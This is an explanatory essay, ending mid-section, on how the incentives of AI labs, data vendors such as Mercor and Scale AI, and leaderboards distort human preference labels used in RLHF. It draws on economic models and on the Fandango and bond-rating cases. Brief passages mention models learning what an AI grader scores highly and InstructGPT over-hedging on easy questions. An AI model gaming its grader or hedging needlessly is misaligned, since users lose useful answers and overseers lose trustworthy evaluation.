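# How the interests of labs, platforms and data vendors shape human preference data

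## How human judgments become a training target

Human preference data are records of what people thought of an AI system's output, most often which of two answers they liked better. Labs, the companies that build AI models, use these records to train and rank chatbots. The best-known training method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes RLHF as a tool for goals that are hard to specify, such as a pleasant tone, and credits it with much of ChatGPT's early success.

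Several organisations stand between the person who makes a judgment and the model that learns from it, each with its own budget, deadlines and customers. Any of them can act as the aggregator, which collects the judgments and turns them into one score or dataset. Their interests can make the result differ from what the people judging believe. Following a single judgment through this process shows where that could happen.

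### One comparison and the people who handle it

In an example from Lambert's book, a user tells a chatbot that they are panicking about a presentation they have to give tomorrow. Answer A is warm: it calls the panic a normal reaction, suggests one practice run and a focus on the one or two points that matter most, and recommends rest. Answer B bluntly tells the user to practise the slides, get some sleep and stop overthinking. Both give much the same advice. A rater (a person who judges AI outputs) picks one, and the record of that choice is a preference label.

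The rater may be a paid contractor. *You Could Be Next*, Josh Dzieza's feature for The Verge and New York Magazine, appears in Chinese as 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026). It describes an out-of-work content marketer, given the pseudonym Katya, who answered an advertisement promising at least $45 an hour. She had to install monitoring software on her computer. In one job, she assessed a chatbot's conversations with real users, including whether it followed instructions and used the right tone. On another project, managers never told her whose model she was training and referred only to "the client".

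Katya's work came through Mercor, a vendor that recruits and manages raters and sells their work to labs. *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (Foody, 2026) put Mercor's value at $20 billion and its network at more than five million experts. A vendor earns the difference between what labs pay it and what it pays raters. Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, about 91% of it from companies that build AI models, and about two-thirds of its revenue goes to its contractors. These figures come from *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese summary of The Information's report on a financial document.

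The lab is the customer, and it wants the data to improve its model soon. In Lambert's account, the lab and the vendor first agree on instructions for the raters, often long documents full of corner cases. The vendor then delivers labels in weekly batches, over perhaps six weeks for a contract of around $500,000. Both sides use the early weeks for calibration, and the lab expects to discard a larger share of those batches. By the fourth or fifth week, it hopes to see the model visibly improving. Sometimes the model doesn't improve, and Lambert thinks labs have probably spent millions of dollars on labels that never reached a final model.

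Ordinary users supply judgments too, usually for free. A platform that runs a chat product can record which answers its users approve of, and it earns money when those users return. Visitors to a public leaderboard vote between anonymous answers, so its operator needs people who want to vote and AI companies that care about the result.

### From choices to a score

Suppose 100 raters see the presentation pair and 70 choose the warm answer. The lab can't train a model directly on that result, because it needs scores for answers that no rater has seen. It therefore trains a reward model, a second AI model that reads a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. The reward model is usually a copy of the chatbot.

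The standard link between choices and numbers is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. If r_A and r_B are the scores of the two answers, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Equal scores give a probability of one half. Solving the formula for the score gap gives r_A − r_B = ln(P / (1 − P)), where P is the level of support for A. The gap is ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, for 70% support and about 2.20 for 90%. Only the gap has meaning, since adding the same number to both scores leaves the probability unchanged.

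Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices in the dataset as probable as possible under this formula. If the presentation pair were the only data, the best fit would be a gap of 0.85. Real datasets contain many pairs, usually with only one rater's choice for each, so the reward model has to combine information across pairs. It learns which features tend to appear in winning answers, such as sympathy or a numbered list, and scores new text by those features.

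Developers then train the chatbot with reinforcement learning. The chatbot writes several answers to each prompt, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the chatbot's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. Some developers skip the separate reward model and train the chatbot directly on the labeled pairs, a method called direct preference optimization, but the labels still determine which answers become more likely.

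The score doesn't record who chose the warm answer, how long they took or what they expected a reviewer to think. It is also 0.85 whether 70% of people firmly prefer warmth or everyone chooses the warm answer with 70% probability.

### What labs use human labels for in 2026

Paid raters used to write many of the example answers that chatbots learned from. Lambert reports that AI models now write most of them, because their answers are better than what most human writers can produce at scale. AI-generated preference labels work about as well as human ones in academic experiments, but the leading labs still guard their human preference data as a competitive advantage. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, still call RLHF the dominant approach to aligning language models with human preferences.

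Their survey is about what labs are adding to it. A single reward number is hard to interpret and combines many aspects of quality. A rubric, which is a written checklist of criteria for grading an answer, keeps them separate. For the presentation question, the criteria might include whether the answer acknowledges the user's stress and whether it offers something to do tonight. Rubrics also address a problem that Dzieza's feature describes. A computer can check code by running it, but no such test exists for a financial analysis or advertising copy, so AI companies have paid professionals billions of dollars to write down what good work looks like. On Katya's first project of this kind, she and several hundred others wrote questions, then ideal answers, then detailed lists of what made an answer ideal. Each task took several hours, and the results went to further reviewers.

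An AI grader usually applies the finished checklist. *Autorubric* (2026) describes a small experiment with 402 prompts, each with about seven expert-curated yes-or-no criteria. One of Google's Gemini models graded the answers, and its scores served as the reward for training a small open model. The average score in training rose from 0.774 to 0.825 by the third pass through the data, then declined. Grading for 50 training steps cost about $12. Almost all the human judgment in this setup is in the checklist, which experts curate once and the grader applies repeatedly.

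Human judgment is also used to check automatic grading against what experts would want. *Rubricon* (2026) tests a method for generating rubrics automatically by training a model with them on 1,204 health prompts, then grading its answers to 500 others against rubrics written by human experts. The model scored higher at every checkpoint than one trained on a rival method's rubrics. The same AI grader scored both the training and the test, so some of the improvement could come from learning what that grader scores highly, although the rival model could have learned this too. The *Autorubric* experiment checked for this problem by having a second grader, from another company, mark fresh answers.

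The remaining large use of human judgments is in leaderboards. Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, shows visitors two anonymous answers side by side and collects their votes. The Bradley–Terry formula also applies here, but each AI model gets a score instead of each answer.

### Why a score can miss what raters believe

Rater belief here means what a rater would say on reflection if nothing depended on the answer. This is an idealisation, and raters may sometimes hold no firm belief. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that some responses don't reflect a stable preference, though many do, especially when one answer is clearly better. When a rater does hold a belief, the final score can differ from it because of random error, real disagreement or incentive distortion.

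Some labeling errors are random, as when a tired rater clicks without reading. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) models these errors as coin flips. A careful rater chooses the warm answer with its true probability p, and a careless one chooses it half the time. If raters judge a share c of comparisons carefully, observed support for the warm answer is c × p + (1 − c) × ½. With p at 70% and a fifth of the labels careless, support drops to 66% and the score gap shrinks from 0.85 to 0.66. The reward model then understates the preference for the warm answer, but given enough labels it still scores that answer higher, because random errors shrink a majority without reversing it.

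Raters can also disagree without anyone making a mistake. Thirty of the hundred raters wanted the blunt answer and may have had good reasons. Their preference can still be lost when a lab trains one model for everybody. The usual objective rewards the chatbot for high scores and penalizes it, with weight β, for drifting from its starting point. If the starting model was equally likely to give either answer, the ideal trained model gives the warm one exp(0.85/β) times as often as the blunt one. At β = 1 that is 7 to 3, the same as the raters. At β = 0.1 it is about 4,800 to 1, so the model almost never gives the blunt answer, even though every label was honest and the reward model fitted the data perfectly.

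Incentive distortion is a systematic gap between rater belief and the final score that comes from someone's interests. Imagine that a vendor's reviewers, in a hurry, tend to query choices of the longer answer, and that 30% of raters respond by always choosing the shorter one. In the presentation pair that is the blunt answer. Support for the warm answer falls to 0.7 × 70%, or 49%, and the score gap changes sign. The reward model now prefers the answer that most raters like less. Buying ten times as many labels from the same vendor would only make it more confident. (Had the same 30% flipped coins, support would have stayed at 64%.)

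Carelessness, disagreement and incentive distortion are hard to tell apart in real data. Liu and colleagues cite several datasets with preference noise above 20%, but a dissenting label looks the same whether the rater slipped, disagreed or was protecting their pay. Carelessness and incentives also overlap more than the definitions suggest. In the same paper, carelessness is a response to the contract. Careful rating takes effort that the company can't observe directly, so the amount of random error depends partly on how the company checks and pays. From here on the subject is incentive distortion, and the other two matter mainly because they are easy to confuse with it.

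### What the score is supposed to match

The standard used so far, that a score should match what the rater believes, isn't always the right one. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles that a rater's judgment can have, and what counts as an error depends on the role.

In the role Coyne calls extension, raters stand in for designers who don't have time to judge every case themselves. Raters are meant to answer as the designers would, so the designers have no reason not to overrule a label they dislike. OpenAI acknowledged this in its 2022 paper on InstructGPT, an early RLHF model whose recipe became the template for the field: "we are aligning to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study". OpenAI also screened prospective raters partly on how far they agreed with the researchers, which is consistent with this role.

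A rater can also supply evidence by knowing something the designers don't. This may be a plain fact, such as whether a medication dose is correct, or a fact about a community, such as whether people would find a phrase offensive. In these cases, the designers should give weight to a label they disagree with, unless they have special expertise of their own. Coyne places Anthropic's early work on helpful and harmless assistants in this category because its researchers mostly let raters interpret those two words for themselves.

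Authority is the most demanding role. Raters with authority settle a question because of who they are, much as a legislature does, and their decision binds the company even when it would have preferred another. Coyne argues that raters can have this role only if they are a random or representative sample of the public and the company has consented to it. The example is whether a chatbot should say who won the 2020 US presidential election or decline to answer, which is a political choice even though the winner is a matter of fact.

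In the example of the panicking presenter, the two answers differ in tone. Coyne puts tone mostly under extension, arguing that a company has a legitimate interest in how its own product talks. If 70% of raters prefer warmth and the lab deliberately trains for bluntness, overriding the raters is not an error. It would be an error if the pair were about a drug dose, or about a matter the lab had promised to leave to the public.

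However, extension excuses only the designers' own choices. When raters under pressure from a vendor's deadline learn to pick whatever passes review, the lab pays for labels that reflect neither what the raters believe nor what the lab would have chosen.

Companies often leave raters' role unstated. InstructGPT's raters had instructions to make sure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", and a rater could reasonably wonder whose idea of harmless to use. Coyne suspects that this vagueness helps explain why raters so often disagree, since some of them may be answering different questions. It is worse when a company tells the public that it deferred to experts or a representative panel but kept the power to select and overrule them. Coyne calls this responsibility laundering, because responsibility for a bad answer then seems to pass to the raters although the company still holds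 most of it.

Coyne's classification relies mainly on how research papers describe their methods, and the clearest examples date from 2022 or earlier. Labs now publish much less about how they collect labels. Lambert points out that outsiders can't check whether a finished model behaves as the raters' instructions specified, so for most commercial chatbots they also can't tell which of these roles the raters had.

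## Why the party that collects the judgments has interests of its own

A lab can count the labels it buys, but it can't see how much thought went into them. Economists call this a principal–agent problem. One party, the principal, pays another, the agent, whose effort it can't observe and whose interests don't fully match its own. The problem arises at least twice in preference data, because the lab pays a vendor and the vendor pays raters.

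The lab buys labels to improve its model, while the vendor wants the lab to accept each batch and sign another contract. The vendor also profits from whatever it saves on raters and reviewers. 茄子 puts Mercor's gross margin, the share of revenue left after direct costs such as contractors' pay, at about 27% in 2025 and 33% in the second quarter of 2026. Mercor expects 46% in 2027 and 56% by 2030, so direct costs would fall from 67 cents of each dollar of revenue to 44 by 2030. Growth and a different mix of services could account for much of that fall, but a manager with such a target still has a reason to question whether a task needs a second reviewer.

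The lab can't easily tell whether the vendor dropped that reviewer. The vendor can't tell whether a rater read both answers to the panicking presenter or glanced at the opening lines and picked the warm one, because the label is the same either way. Neither can pay for careful reading directly, so they pay for measurable things that usually go with it.

### Effort goes to what the contract measures

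*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) examines jobs that have several parts, only some of which the employer can measure. One of its examples is a plan to pay teachers according to pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while critics expected them to drop whatever the tests left out, such as curiosity and creative thinking. Factory piece rates carry a similar risk, since workers may produce more goods of lower quality if volume is easy to count and quality isn't.

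In their model, the agent divides effort among activities and receives a fixed wage plus a bonus for each unit of measured performance. The agent expands a rewarded activity until one more unit costs as much in effort as it earns. When activities compete for the same attention, a bonus for one makes the others more expensive to do. Suppose a lab can measure a vendor's speed but not its care. For an agent who doesn't mind risk, their formula reduces to

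best bonus for speed = V_s − k × V_c

Here V_s is what one more unit of speed is worth to the lab, V_c is what one more unit of care is worth, and k is the care lost when the vendor adds a unit of speed. If speed is worth $1, care is worth $2 and k is 0.4, the best bonus is 20 cents per unit of speed, whereas a lab that ignored care would offer the full dollar. At k = 0.5 the best bonus is zero. If the vendor dislikes risk and the measure of speed is noisy, the best bonus moves closer to zero.

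Holmstrom and Milgrom also describe a case where any bonus does harm. A homeowner can check whether a building contractor finishes on time but can't measure attention to detail, and the job is worthless without that attention. Time the contractor spends on one leaves less for the other. If the homeowner offers a bonus for punctuality, the contractor puts all their effort into finishing on time, so the homeowner does best by paying a fixed sum.

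This works only because the model assumes that people do some work willingly and, when pay doesn't favor either activity, will divide their time as asked. *Economics of Sourcing Human Data* (Santy, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2025) argues that data platforms reduce this willingness by relying on payment. It cites an experiment in which preschool children who had been promised a reward for drawing later drew less in their free time. It is hard to generalize from preschool children to professionals on hourly contracts, but the paper also points out that quantity is simple to measure while machine learning has no agreed definition of data quality, which applies more readily to professional work.

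Buyers can add a measure that seems closer to quality: the agreement rate, the share of items on which a rater gives the same answer as other raters or a reviewer. When a question has a clear answer, careful raters agree on it, which raises their agreement rate. The rate also rises when raters guess what the reviewer expects.

Suppose a vendor pays $2 for every label that matches the reviewer's. A careful rater finishes 10 comparisons an hour, matches on 80% of them and earns $16. Another rater skims 30, always picks the better-formatted answer, matches on 65% and earns $39. The vendor then pays only raters who match at least 75% of the time. That removes the skimmer, but a rater who has studied the reviewer's habits might finish 20 an hour, match on 90% and earn $36. The careful rater still earns $16, and some of their mismatches may have been honest disagreement.

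The lab's contract with the vendor can go wrong in the same way. If it specifies a number of labels and a minimum agreement rate, the vendor can meet those terms by hiring better raters and giving them more time, but it would probably be cheaper to write narrower instructions or drop raters who often disagree with the others.

Holmstrom and Milgrom leave room for performance pay, noting that manufacturers who use piece rates often monitor quality closely as well. Their theory also favors employees over outside contractors when performance is hard to measure, and they cite evidence that electronics firms used their own sales staff where individual sales were difficult to track. Some labs may be moving that way. Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, said in 2025 that many wanted to hire labelers in-house, according to Ada Derana's *Google, Scale AI's largest customer, plans split after Meta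 deal* (2025), a reprint of a Reuters report. However, the advantage Foody mentioned was data security, not better measurement.

### A small model of a biased aggregator

Even if every rater works carefully, the aggregator still decides what to report. Let t be the true score, meaning the one that would match rater belief, and m the score the aggregator reports. It gains b for each unit by which m rises. Departing from the truth has an expected cost of c(m − t)², so large departures cost disproportionately more than small ones. The aggregator's payoff is

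U(m) = b × m − c(m − t)²

One more unit of m brings in b and adds 2c(m − t) to the expected cost. The best report is where these are equal:

m = t + b/(2c)

The reported score is too high by b/(2c). We can write c as q × k, where q is the probability that someone detects the departure and k is the severity of the consequences.

Suppose a vendor's raters would give a lab's new model a true satisfaction score of 70 out of 100. The lab's product team prefers high scores, and each extra point is worth $20,000 to the vendor in future business. If the lab discovers a gap between the reported and true scores, the vendor loses $10,000 times the square of the gap, and the chance of discovery is one in four. Then c is $10,000/4 = $2,500, and the vendor does best with a bias of 20,000/(2 × 2,500) = 4 points, so it reports 74. It gains $80,000 and expects to lose $40,000, for an expected net gain of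 $40,000.

The bias falls to 2 points if the chance of discovery doubles to one in two, the gain per point halves to $10,000, or the penalty doubles. Nothing else in the formula reduces it. The true score doesn't affect the bias, so a vendor whose clients' models improve from 70 to 80 will report 84. The number of raters doesn't affect it either, so buying more labels won't reduce it.

Outsiders rarely know b and c, so they usually can't correct the score by subtracting 4 points. The values also differ between aggregators, which can change how models rank. Suppose one vendor adds 1 point to a client's model with a true score of 72, and another adds 4 points to a client's model with a true score of 70. The published scores are 73 and 74, so the worse model ranks higher.

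The model's least realistic feature may be that everybody cheats a little, because a tiny departure costs almost nothing. If any detectable departure carried an extra expected loss of more than $40,000, say because senior staff would resign over it, this vendor would report 70. Professional norms may therefore prevent more cheating than the formula suggests. But an aggregator can also move m without inventing a number, by choosing which raters to keep, which labels to discard or how to round.

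### Film ratings on a site that sold tickets

Fandango, a website that sold cinema tickets, also displayed users' ratings of the films. In 2015 Walt Hickey of FiveThirtyEight, a data journalism site, compared the stars shown on Fandango's pages with the averages in the pages' code. *Fandango movie ratings* (Guo, 2025) reports that the site's rounding had raised the ratings of roughly 40% of the sampled films by 0.3 to 0.5 stars. Normal rounding to the nearest half-star can't move an average by more than 0.25.

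Always rounding up would produce about the same 40% figure, because four of the ten possible last digits (.1, .2, .6 and .7) would rise by 0.3 or 0.4 stars. If all ten digits were equally common, the rule would add 0.2 stars to the average film. It wouldn't explain every case, since HuffPost's *Fandango's Movie Ratings Are Full Of Crap, Says FiveThirtyEight* mentions one film that gained a full star for no apparent reason.

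Fandango called the rounding a bug. In TheWrap's *Fandango Blames Inflated Movie Scores on Computer Glitch*, a spokesperson said that the error affected only the desktop site, that the mobile apps showed the correct averages and that the company was fixing the problem. Fandango denied inflating ratings to sell tickets. Guo considers it unclear whether the rounding was deliberate. The case doesn't prove intent, but a company that earns money from tickets has less reason to look for a bug that raises ratings than for one that lowers them.

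FiveThirtyEight also found that Fandango's stars were higher than IMDb's user ratings 79% of the time and higher than Metacritic's user scores 86% of the time. These comparisons are weaker evidence than the rounding because, as TheWrap points out, many of Fandango's users had bought tickets in advance and were probably keen on the film already. The rounding evidence avoids this problem because it compares the stars Fandango displayed with its own users' ratings, so the stars would have been too high even if every user had voted honestly.

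### Bond ratings and who pays for them

Investors used to pay credit rating agencies to grade how likely a borrower was to repay its bonds. In 1970, Moody's began charging the issuers, the companies whose bonds it rated, and its competitor S&P did the same in July 1974. For the four years in between, the two agencies rated the same bonds but were paid by different parties, which gave researchers an unusually good comparison.

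*Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compares Moody's and S&P's ratings of bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's for the same bond. After S&P began charging issuers too, its ratings rose until the difference disappeared. The average increase was about 20% of a rating category, and it lowered the issuer's borrowing cost by roughly 0.1 percentage points, or $51,000 a year in 1974 money. S&P's ratings rose only for bonds where it had more to gain, such as those likely to bring in higher fees, or where the issuer had more reason to want a better grade.

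However, a higher rating isn't necessarily less accurate. In *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties*, Bonsall (2014) compared the ratings with what later happened to the companies. Agencies paid by issuers became better and faster at predicting default relative to agencies paid by investors, and their more optimistic ratings predicted higher profits. Bonsall attributes this to issuers sharing more private information with the agencies they pay.

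Both papers find that ratings were higher when issuers paid, but they disagree about whether the earlier ratings were too low. The rise was limited to bonds with larger conflicts of interest, which favors Jiang and colleagues' interpretation, although the issuers with the most to gain from a better grade may also have had the most information to share. Bonsall's test checks accuracy more directly, because a bond eventually either defaults or doesn't. Preference data usually lacks such a test. No later event shows whether the warm answer about the presentation deserved its score, so a bias in that score is harder to detect, which means a smaller q in the model.

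Charging the people who use the ratings doesn't remove the conflict of interest either. In an experiment described in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018), participants who rated companies for a paying investor tended to give ratings that suited that investor's position. The bias was smaller when the rated company had more sophisticated investors who might scrutinize the result. The researchers call this evidence preliminary.

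A leaderboard that takes money from the companies it ranks, as Arena does, resembles a credit rating agency paid by the issuers it rates. A data vendor is more like an agency paid by investors, because its client will use the data. This arrangement seems safer because a lab has little use for labels that mislead it, but a lab can still want a particular result. If its executives have already decided to release a warmer chatbot, they will welcome labels that favor warmth, whether or not those labels reflect what raters believe.

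### Repeat business and buyers who test

Vendors also have reasons to be accurate, most obviously to win the next contract. Suppose a vendor has a contract of around $500,000, like the one Lambert describes, and a gross margin of 33%, like Mercor's, so that it makes $165,000 in gross profit. Suppose also that skipping a round of review would save it $50,000, but that a lab that found out would cancel four future contracts worth $660,000 in gross profit. Skipping the review is then profitable only if the chance of discovery is below about 8%. If the vendor expects only one more contract, the threshold rises to about 30%.

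Reputation works best when both sides expect a long relationship, and in this market they may not. *Meta's Scale stake triggers customer exodus*, from the investment research firm Sacra, cites a description of labeling as a commodity service with low switching costs. Low switching costs make it easy for a lab to punish a bad vendor by leaving, but also to leave a good one, so vendors gain less from having been honest.

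Buyers can test the data instead of trusting the seller. Innodata, a listed data vendor, told investors in its *INOD Q4 2025 Earnings Call* that it trains the customer's model, or a similar one, on a sample dataset and increases production only after measuring an improvement. This is the vendor's account of its own sales process, but the method addresses the principal–agent problem because it rewards the vendor for the effect of the labels instead of their number.

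How much it helps depends on how the buyer measures improvement. Bad labels should show up quickly if the task is to write code that runs. But if the test is whether another group of raters likes the new answers, and they work under the same instructions and agreement targets as the first group, the test can repeat the distortion and make it look like progress. Holmstrom and Milgrom's result applies here too, because effort will go to whatever the test covers.

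### A few large customers

Vendors depend on a small number of buyers. Weinberg and Hornstein report in *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* that model makers accounted for 91% of Mercor's revenue in the first half of 2026, or roughly $560 million. Mercor's total revenue in those six months was 70% higher than in the whole of 2025. Its customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, according to Dina (2026) in *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune*. Innodata depends even more heavily on a single buyer, which accounted for 58% of its revenue in 2025, up from 48% the year before, according to its annual filing.

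Scale AI's experience shows how quickly such customers can leave. In June 2025 Meta agreed to pay $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale, then a leading vendor, and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang. Google had been Scale's largest customer, accounting for about $150 million of its $870 million revenue in 2024, and had planned to spend $200 million in 2025. Ada Derana reports that within days of the news Google was planning to leave and talking to Scale's competitors, while Microsoft and xAI were also pulling back. The chief executive of Handshake, a rival vendor, said demand for its services had "tripled overnight".

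These customers were worried about confidentiality, because labs share unreleased products and research plans with their vendors, and Meta competes with those labs. The reporting doesn't suggest that Google had found anything wrong with Scale's labels. OpenAI's departure is closer to a judgment on quality. Metz (2025), in *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup’s Meta deal*, reports that a spokesperson said OpenAI had begun winding down the work before the deal because it needed more expertise than Scale could provide. Only a week before that statement, though, OpenAI's finance chief had signaled that the company would keep working with Scale.

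Mercor also lost business over security when Meta paused its work with the company after a supply-chain attack in March 2026. 茄子 reports that the work hadn't resumed by late July. Meta is also the clearest reported case of a buyer leaving a vendor over poor data. Casilli's *The Meta-Scale AI Partnership* cites TechCrunch reporting that Meta found Scale's work below the promised standard and moved to Mercor and Surge, another vendor, despite owning almost half of Scale. Casilli is a fierce critic of the industry, but if the account is right, bad labels can drive away even a buyer that owns part of the vendor.

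The threat of losing a client is therefore real, and losing a dominant customer could put a vendor out of business. In the model, this means a high k. It has little effect on q, because a leak or a change of ownership is easier to notice than a batch of labels that leans toward what the reviewer wanted. Concentration also raises b, because a vendor that gets more than half its revenue from one lab has much to gain from pleasing that lab, even when the vendor's raters don't like the lab's new model.

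Labs also leave vendors that fail them, but a vendor can fail the raters without failing the lab. If raters prefer a blunt answer and the vendor delivers labels favoring the warm one the lab hoped for, no customer has a complaint. The lab's self-interest gives some protection when the judgments serve as evidence, where the lab needs an accurate answer, or as extension, where the lab has the right to choose. It gives very little when the lab has promised to let raters or the public decide.

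Ownership ties between buyers and vendors continue. The Information's *Nvidia Discusses Funding Its AI Data Supplier Mercor* describes funding talks between Mercor and Nvidia, which uses Mercor's data for its own open models. Nvidia then joined Mercor's $750 million funding round, according to a Gulf News report cited in EconoTimes' *Mercor’s $20 Billion Valuation Lifts Each Founder’s Estimated Wealth to $4.2 Billion* (2026). At a $20 billion valuation, the entire round would amount to less than 4% of Mercor, compared with Meta's 49% stake in Scale.

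Mercor wants to depend less on the large labs. It expects AI startups and large corporations to bring in more revenue than model makers by 2028, and the model makers' share to fall below a third by 2030. Foody wrote in November 2026 that Fortune 500 companies were already adopting the services Mercor built for the labs. With more customers, each one would matter less, which should lower b. But the experiment with investor-paid ratings found less bias where sophisticated investors were watching, and a bank training its first model is less likely than OpenAI to notice a bad batch.

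## Choosing the raters and writing their instructions

An aggregator can influence a score before it has any labels, by choosing who will judge the answers and what to ask them. These choices can determine much of the result even if every rater works honestly and nobody alters a number. They are also unlikely to look like misconduct, since every labeling project needs raters and instructions.

### Hiring people who agree with the researchers

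OpenAI's InstructGPT project is old by the standards of the field, but its researchers disclosed a lot about their raters. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes a team of about 40 contractors found through the freelance site Upwork and Scale AI. In a screening test, candidates flagged sensitive text, such as toxic or political passages, and ranked several answers to the same prompt. The researchers measured how often candidates agreed with the researchers' labels on both tasks. Candidates also wrote answers to delicate prompts, which the researchers graded from 1 to 7, and named the topics or cultural groups for which they felt able to recognize sensitive speech. The researchers used 75% agreement and a grade of 6 as soft cutoffs, then made the final choice subjectively.

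A test like this selects for both skill and shared taste. Suppose half the candidates prefer warm answers and the other half, like the researchers, prefer blunt ones. Candidates who share the researchers' taste match them on 85% of questions, and the others on 65%. If the test has 20 questions and passing requires 15 matches, about 93% of the first group pass but only 25% of the second, so 79% of the resulting team prefer blunt answers. A reward model trained on that team's choices would score the blunt answer to the panicking presenter about 1.3 higher, even though the candidates were evenly split.

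A standard of 75% is demanding for judgments of taste. Researchers on an earlier project on summaries, which Ouyang and colleagues cite for comparison, agreed with one another only about 73% of the time.

OpenAI's own check suggests that the screening made little difference. The company hired a second group from the same vendors without giving them the test, and these raters preferred InstructGPT to its predecessor, GPT-3, about as often as the screened raters did. They also agreed with one another slightly more often, 77% of the time against 73%. However, InstructGPT was so much better than GPT-3 that people with different tastes could agree about it. The screened raters chose the largest version over GPT-3 85% of the time. Two teams that agree on that comparison could still differ over tone or politics, and OpenAI's researchers call for more work on cases where people disagree.

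The paper acknowledges several influences on the preferences it recorded besides the researchers' own, which Coyne emphasizes. The raters were paid for the work and knew who had given them their instructions. Most were English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia, and three quarters of the 19 who answered a survey were under 35. The prompts came from OpenAI's customers, who had joined through a waitlist that began with OpenAI employees. To save money, OpenAI usually had only one contractor label each comparison, so the data rarely showed where raters disagreed.

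For current models, most of the information about how raters are selected comes from vendors and workers, not from the labs. The size of Mercor's network, for instance, doesn't show who rated a particular model. A worker at xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, said in Business Insider's *Inside Grok's war on woke* that the training process for new raters seemed designed to filter out people with left-leaning beliefs. This is one person's impression, and xAI didn't respond to the reporters. If the impression is right, the process would work much like the hypothetical test above, with politics in place of tone.

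### Changing the instructions

OpenAI also told its InstructGPT raters what to prioritize, and it changed the order between stages. When labeling training data, raters put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. For the final evaluation, OpenAI reversed the order. Ouyang and colleagues explain in their paper that truthfulness and harmlessness were what they really cared about. If a user had asked for help with something dangerous, a careful rater could have ranked the same two answers one way in the first stage and the opposite way in the second. The researchers said that training for harmlessness required difficult design decisions, which they left to later work.

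Raters were told to reward epistemic humility, meaning honesty about uncertainty, which may be why the finished model sometimes hedged on easy questions. When a user asked about firing a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it listed factors that made the outcome hard to predict. The authors suspect that the instruction led raters to reward hedging and that the reward model learned the pattern.

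### Asking for an opinion or for a rule

In these instructions, OpenAI gave raters long definitions of "helpful" and "harmless" to apply, but told them in borderline cases to ask themselves which answer they would rather receive from a customer assistant. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, argue that dataset creators should choose one of these two approaches. Raters can either give their own view, as in a survey (descriptive labeling), or apply the view written into the guidelines, whether or not they share it (prescriptive labeling).

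Their experiment shows how much the results can differ. They randomly assigned 60 people to three groups of 20, and everyone labeled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. The first group said whether they personally felt a post was hateful. The second group had detailed guidelines and decided whether a post met the criteria for hate speech. The third group answered the same question as the second but had only a short definition.

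On average, two people in the first group gave a post the same label 73.9% of the time, compared with 93.7% in the second and 72.5% in the third. Fleiss' kappa, a measure that corrects for chance and equals 1 when everyone always agrees, was 0.20, 0.78 and 0.15. Asking about criteria made no difference by itself, so the extra agreement came from the detailed guidelines.

If every post had divided people in the same proportion, the minority would have been about 15% in the first group and 3% in the second. For a pair of chatbot answers, the same drop in the minority's share would raise the Bradley–Terry score gap from 1.7 to 3.4, making the reward model more confident even though no rater had changed their mind.

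If a vendor's agreement rate rises like this, a lab can conclude that raters understood the guidelines, but not that people agree about hate speech.

At least some raters of current products follow guidelines when they choose between responses. casilli.fr's *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)* (2025) reprints a Guardian report that quotes raters at GlobalLogic, a contractor for Google. One of them, who had worked on Google's Gemini chatbot and AI search summaries, described her job as choosing whichever of two responses better fitted the guidelines and then rating any violations. Her preference label would look the same as one from a rater who simply liked the answer.

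### Describing something and judging it

Even when a company wants raters to apply its rule, it has to decide how to word the question. It can ask whether an answer breaks the rule, or it can ask only whether the answer contains what the rule prohibits and work out the verdict itself. Logically, both methods should give the same result.

*Judging facts, judging norms* (Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues, 2023) tested this with four invented rules: a dress code, a school meal policy, an apartment building's policy on dogs and a forum's comment policy. Each prohibited three features, such as high sugar content in a meal. Some participants said whether each feature was present in an item, without seeing the rule. If a participant said yes to any feature, the researchers counted a violation. Others read the rule, judged whether the item broke it and then selected the features that justified their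 verdict. Each setting had 2,000 items, and 20 people labeled each item under each method.

Describing features produced more violations in all four settings. The average difference was less than 8 percentage points for clothing and comments and between 15 and 20 for meals and dogs. The difference was statistically significant for 37.8% of individual meals and 63.3% of the meals whose features people disagreed about, but for only 3.5% of all comments.

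The researchers ruled out the explanation that people who had read the rule simply knew more about the situation, because a difference remained when the describers were told what the clothes, meals, dogs or comments were for. They suggest that people who judge a violation give the benefit of the doubt because a wrong verdict, unlike a wrong description, could harm someone.

AI models trained on the two sets of labels showed the same difference. Those trained on descriptions found too many violations, and they lost about as much accuracy as if 20% to 40% of the training labels had been corrupted. Accuracy meant agreement with the people who judged violations directly, so the test favored models trained on such judgments. The study does not settle which procedure is right. All the participants came from one online marketplace, Amazon's Mechanical Turk, and other groups might judge violations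 differently.

An aggregator can therefore change how many violations it finds without changing the rule or the items. A company worried about scandals could ask raters whether an answer contains medical advice, while one that wanted fewer refusals could ask whether the answer broke its rule on medical advice. None of this shows that a lab has chosen its wording for this purpose. Balagopalan and colleagues suspect that developers often train on factual labels simply because they can get them cheaply from public sources.

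### Examples that raters copy

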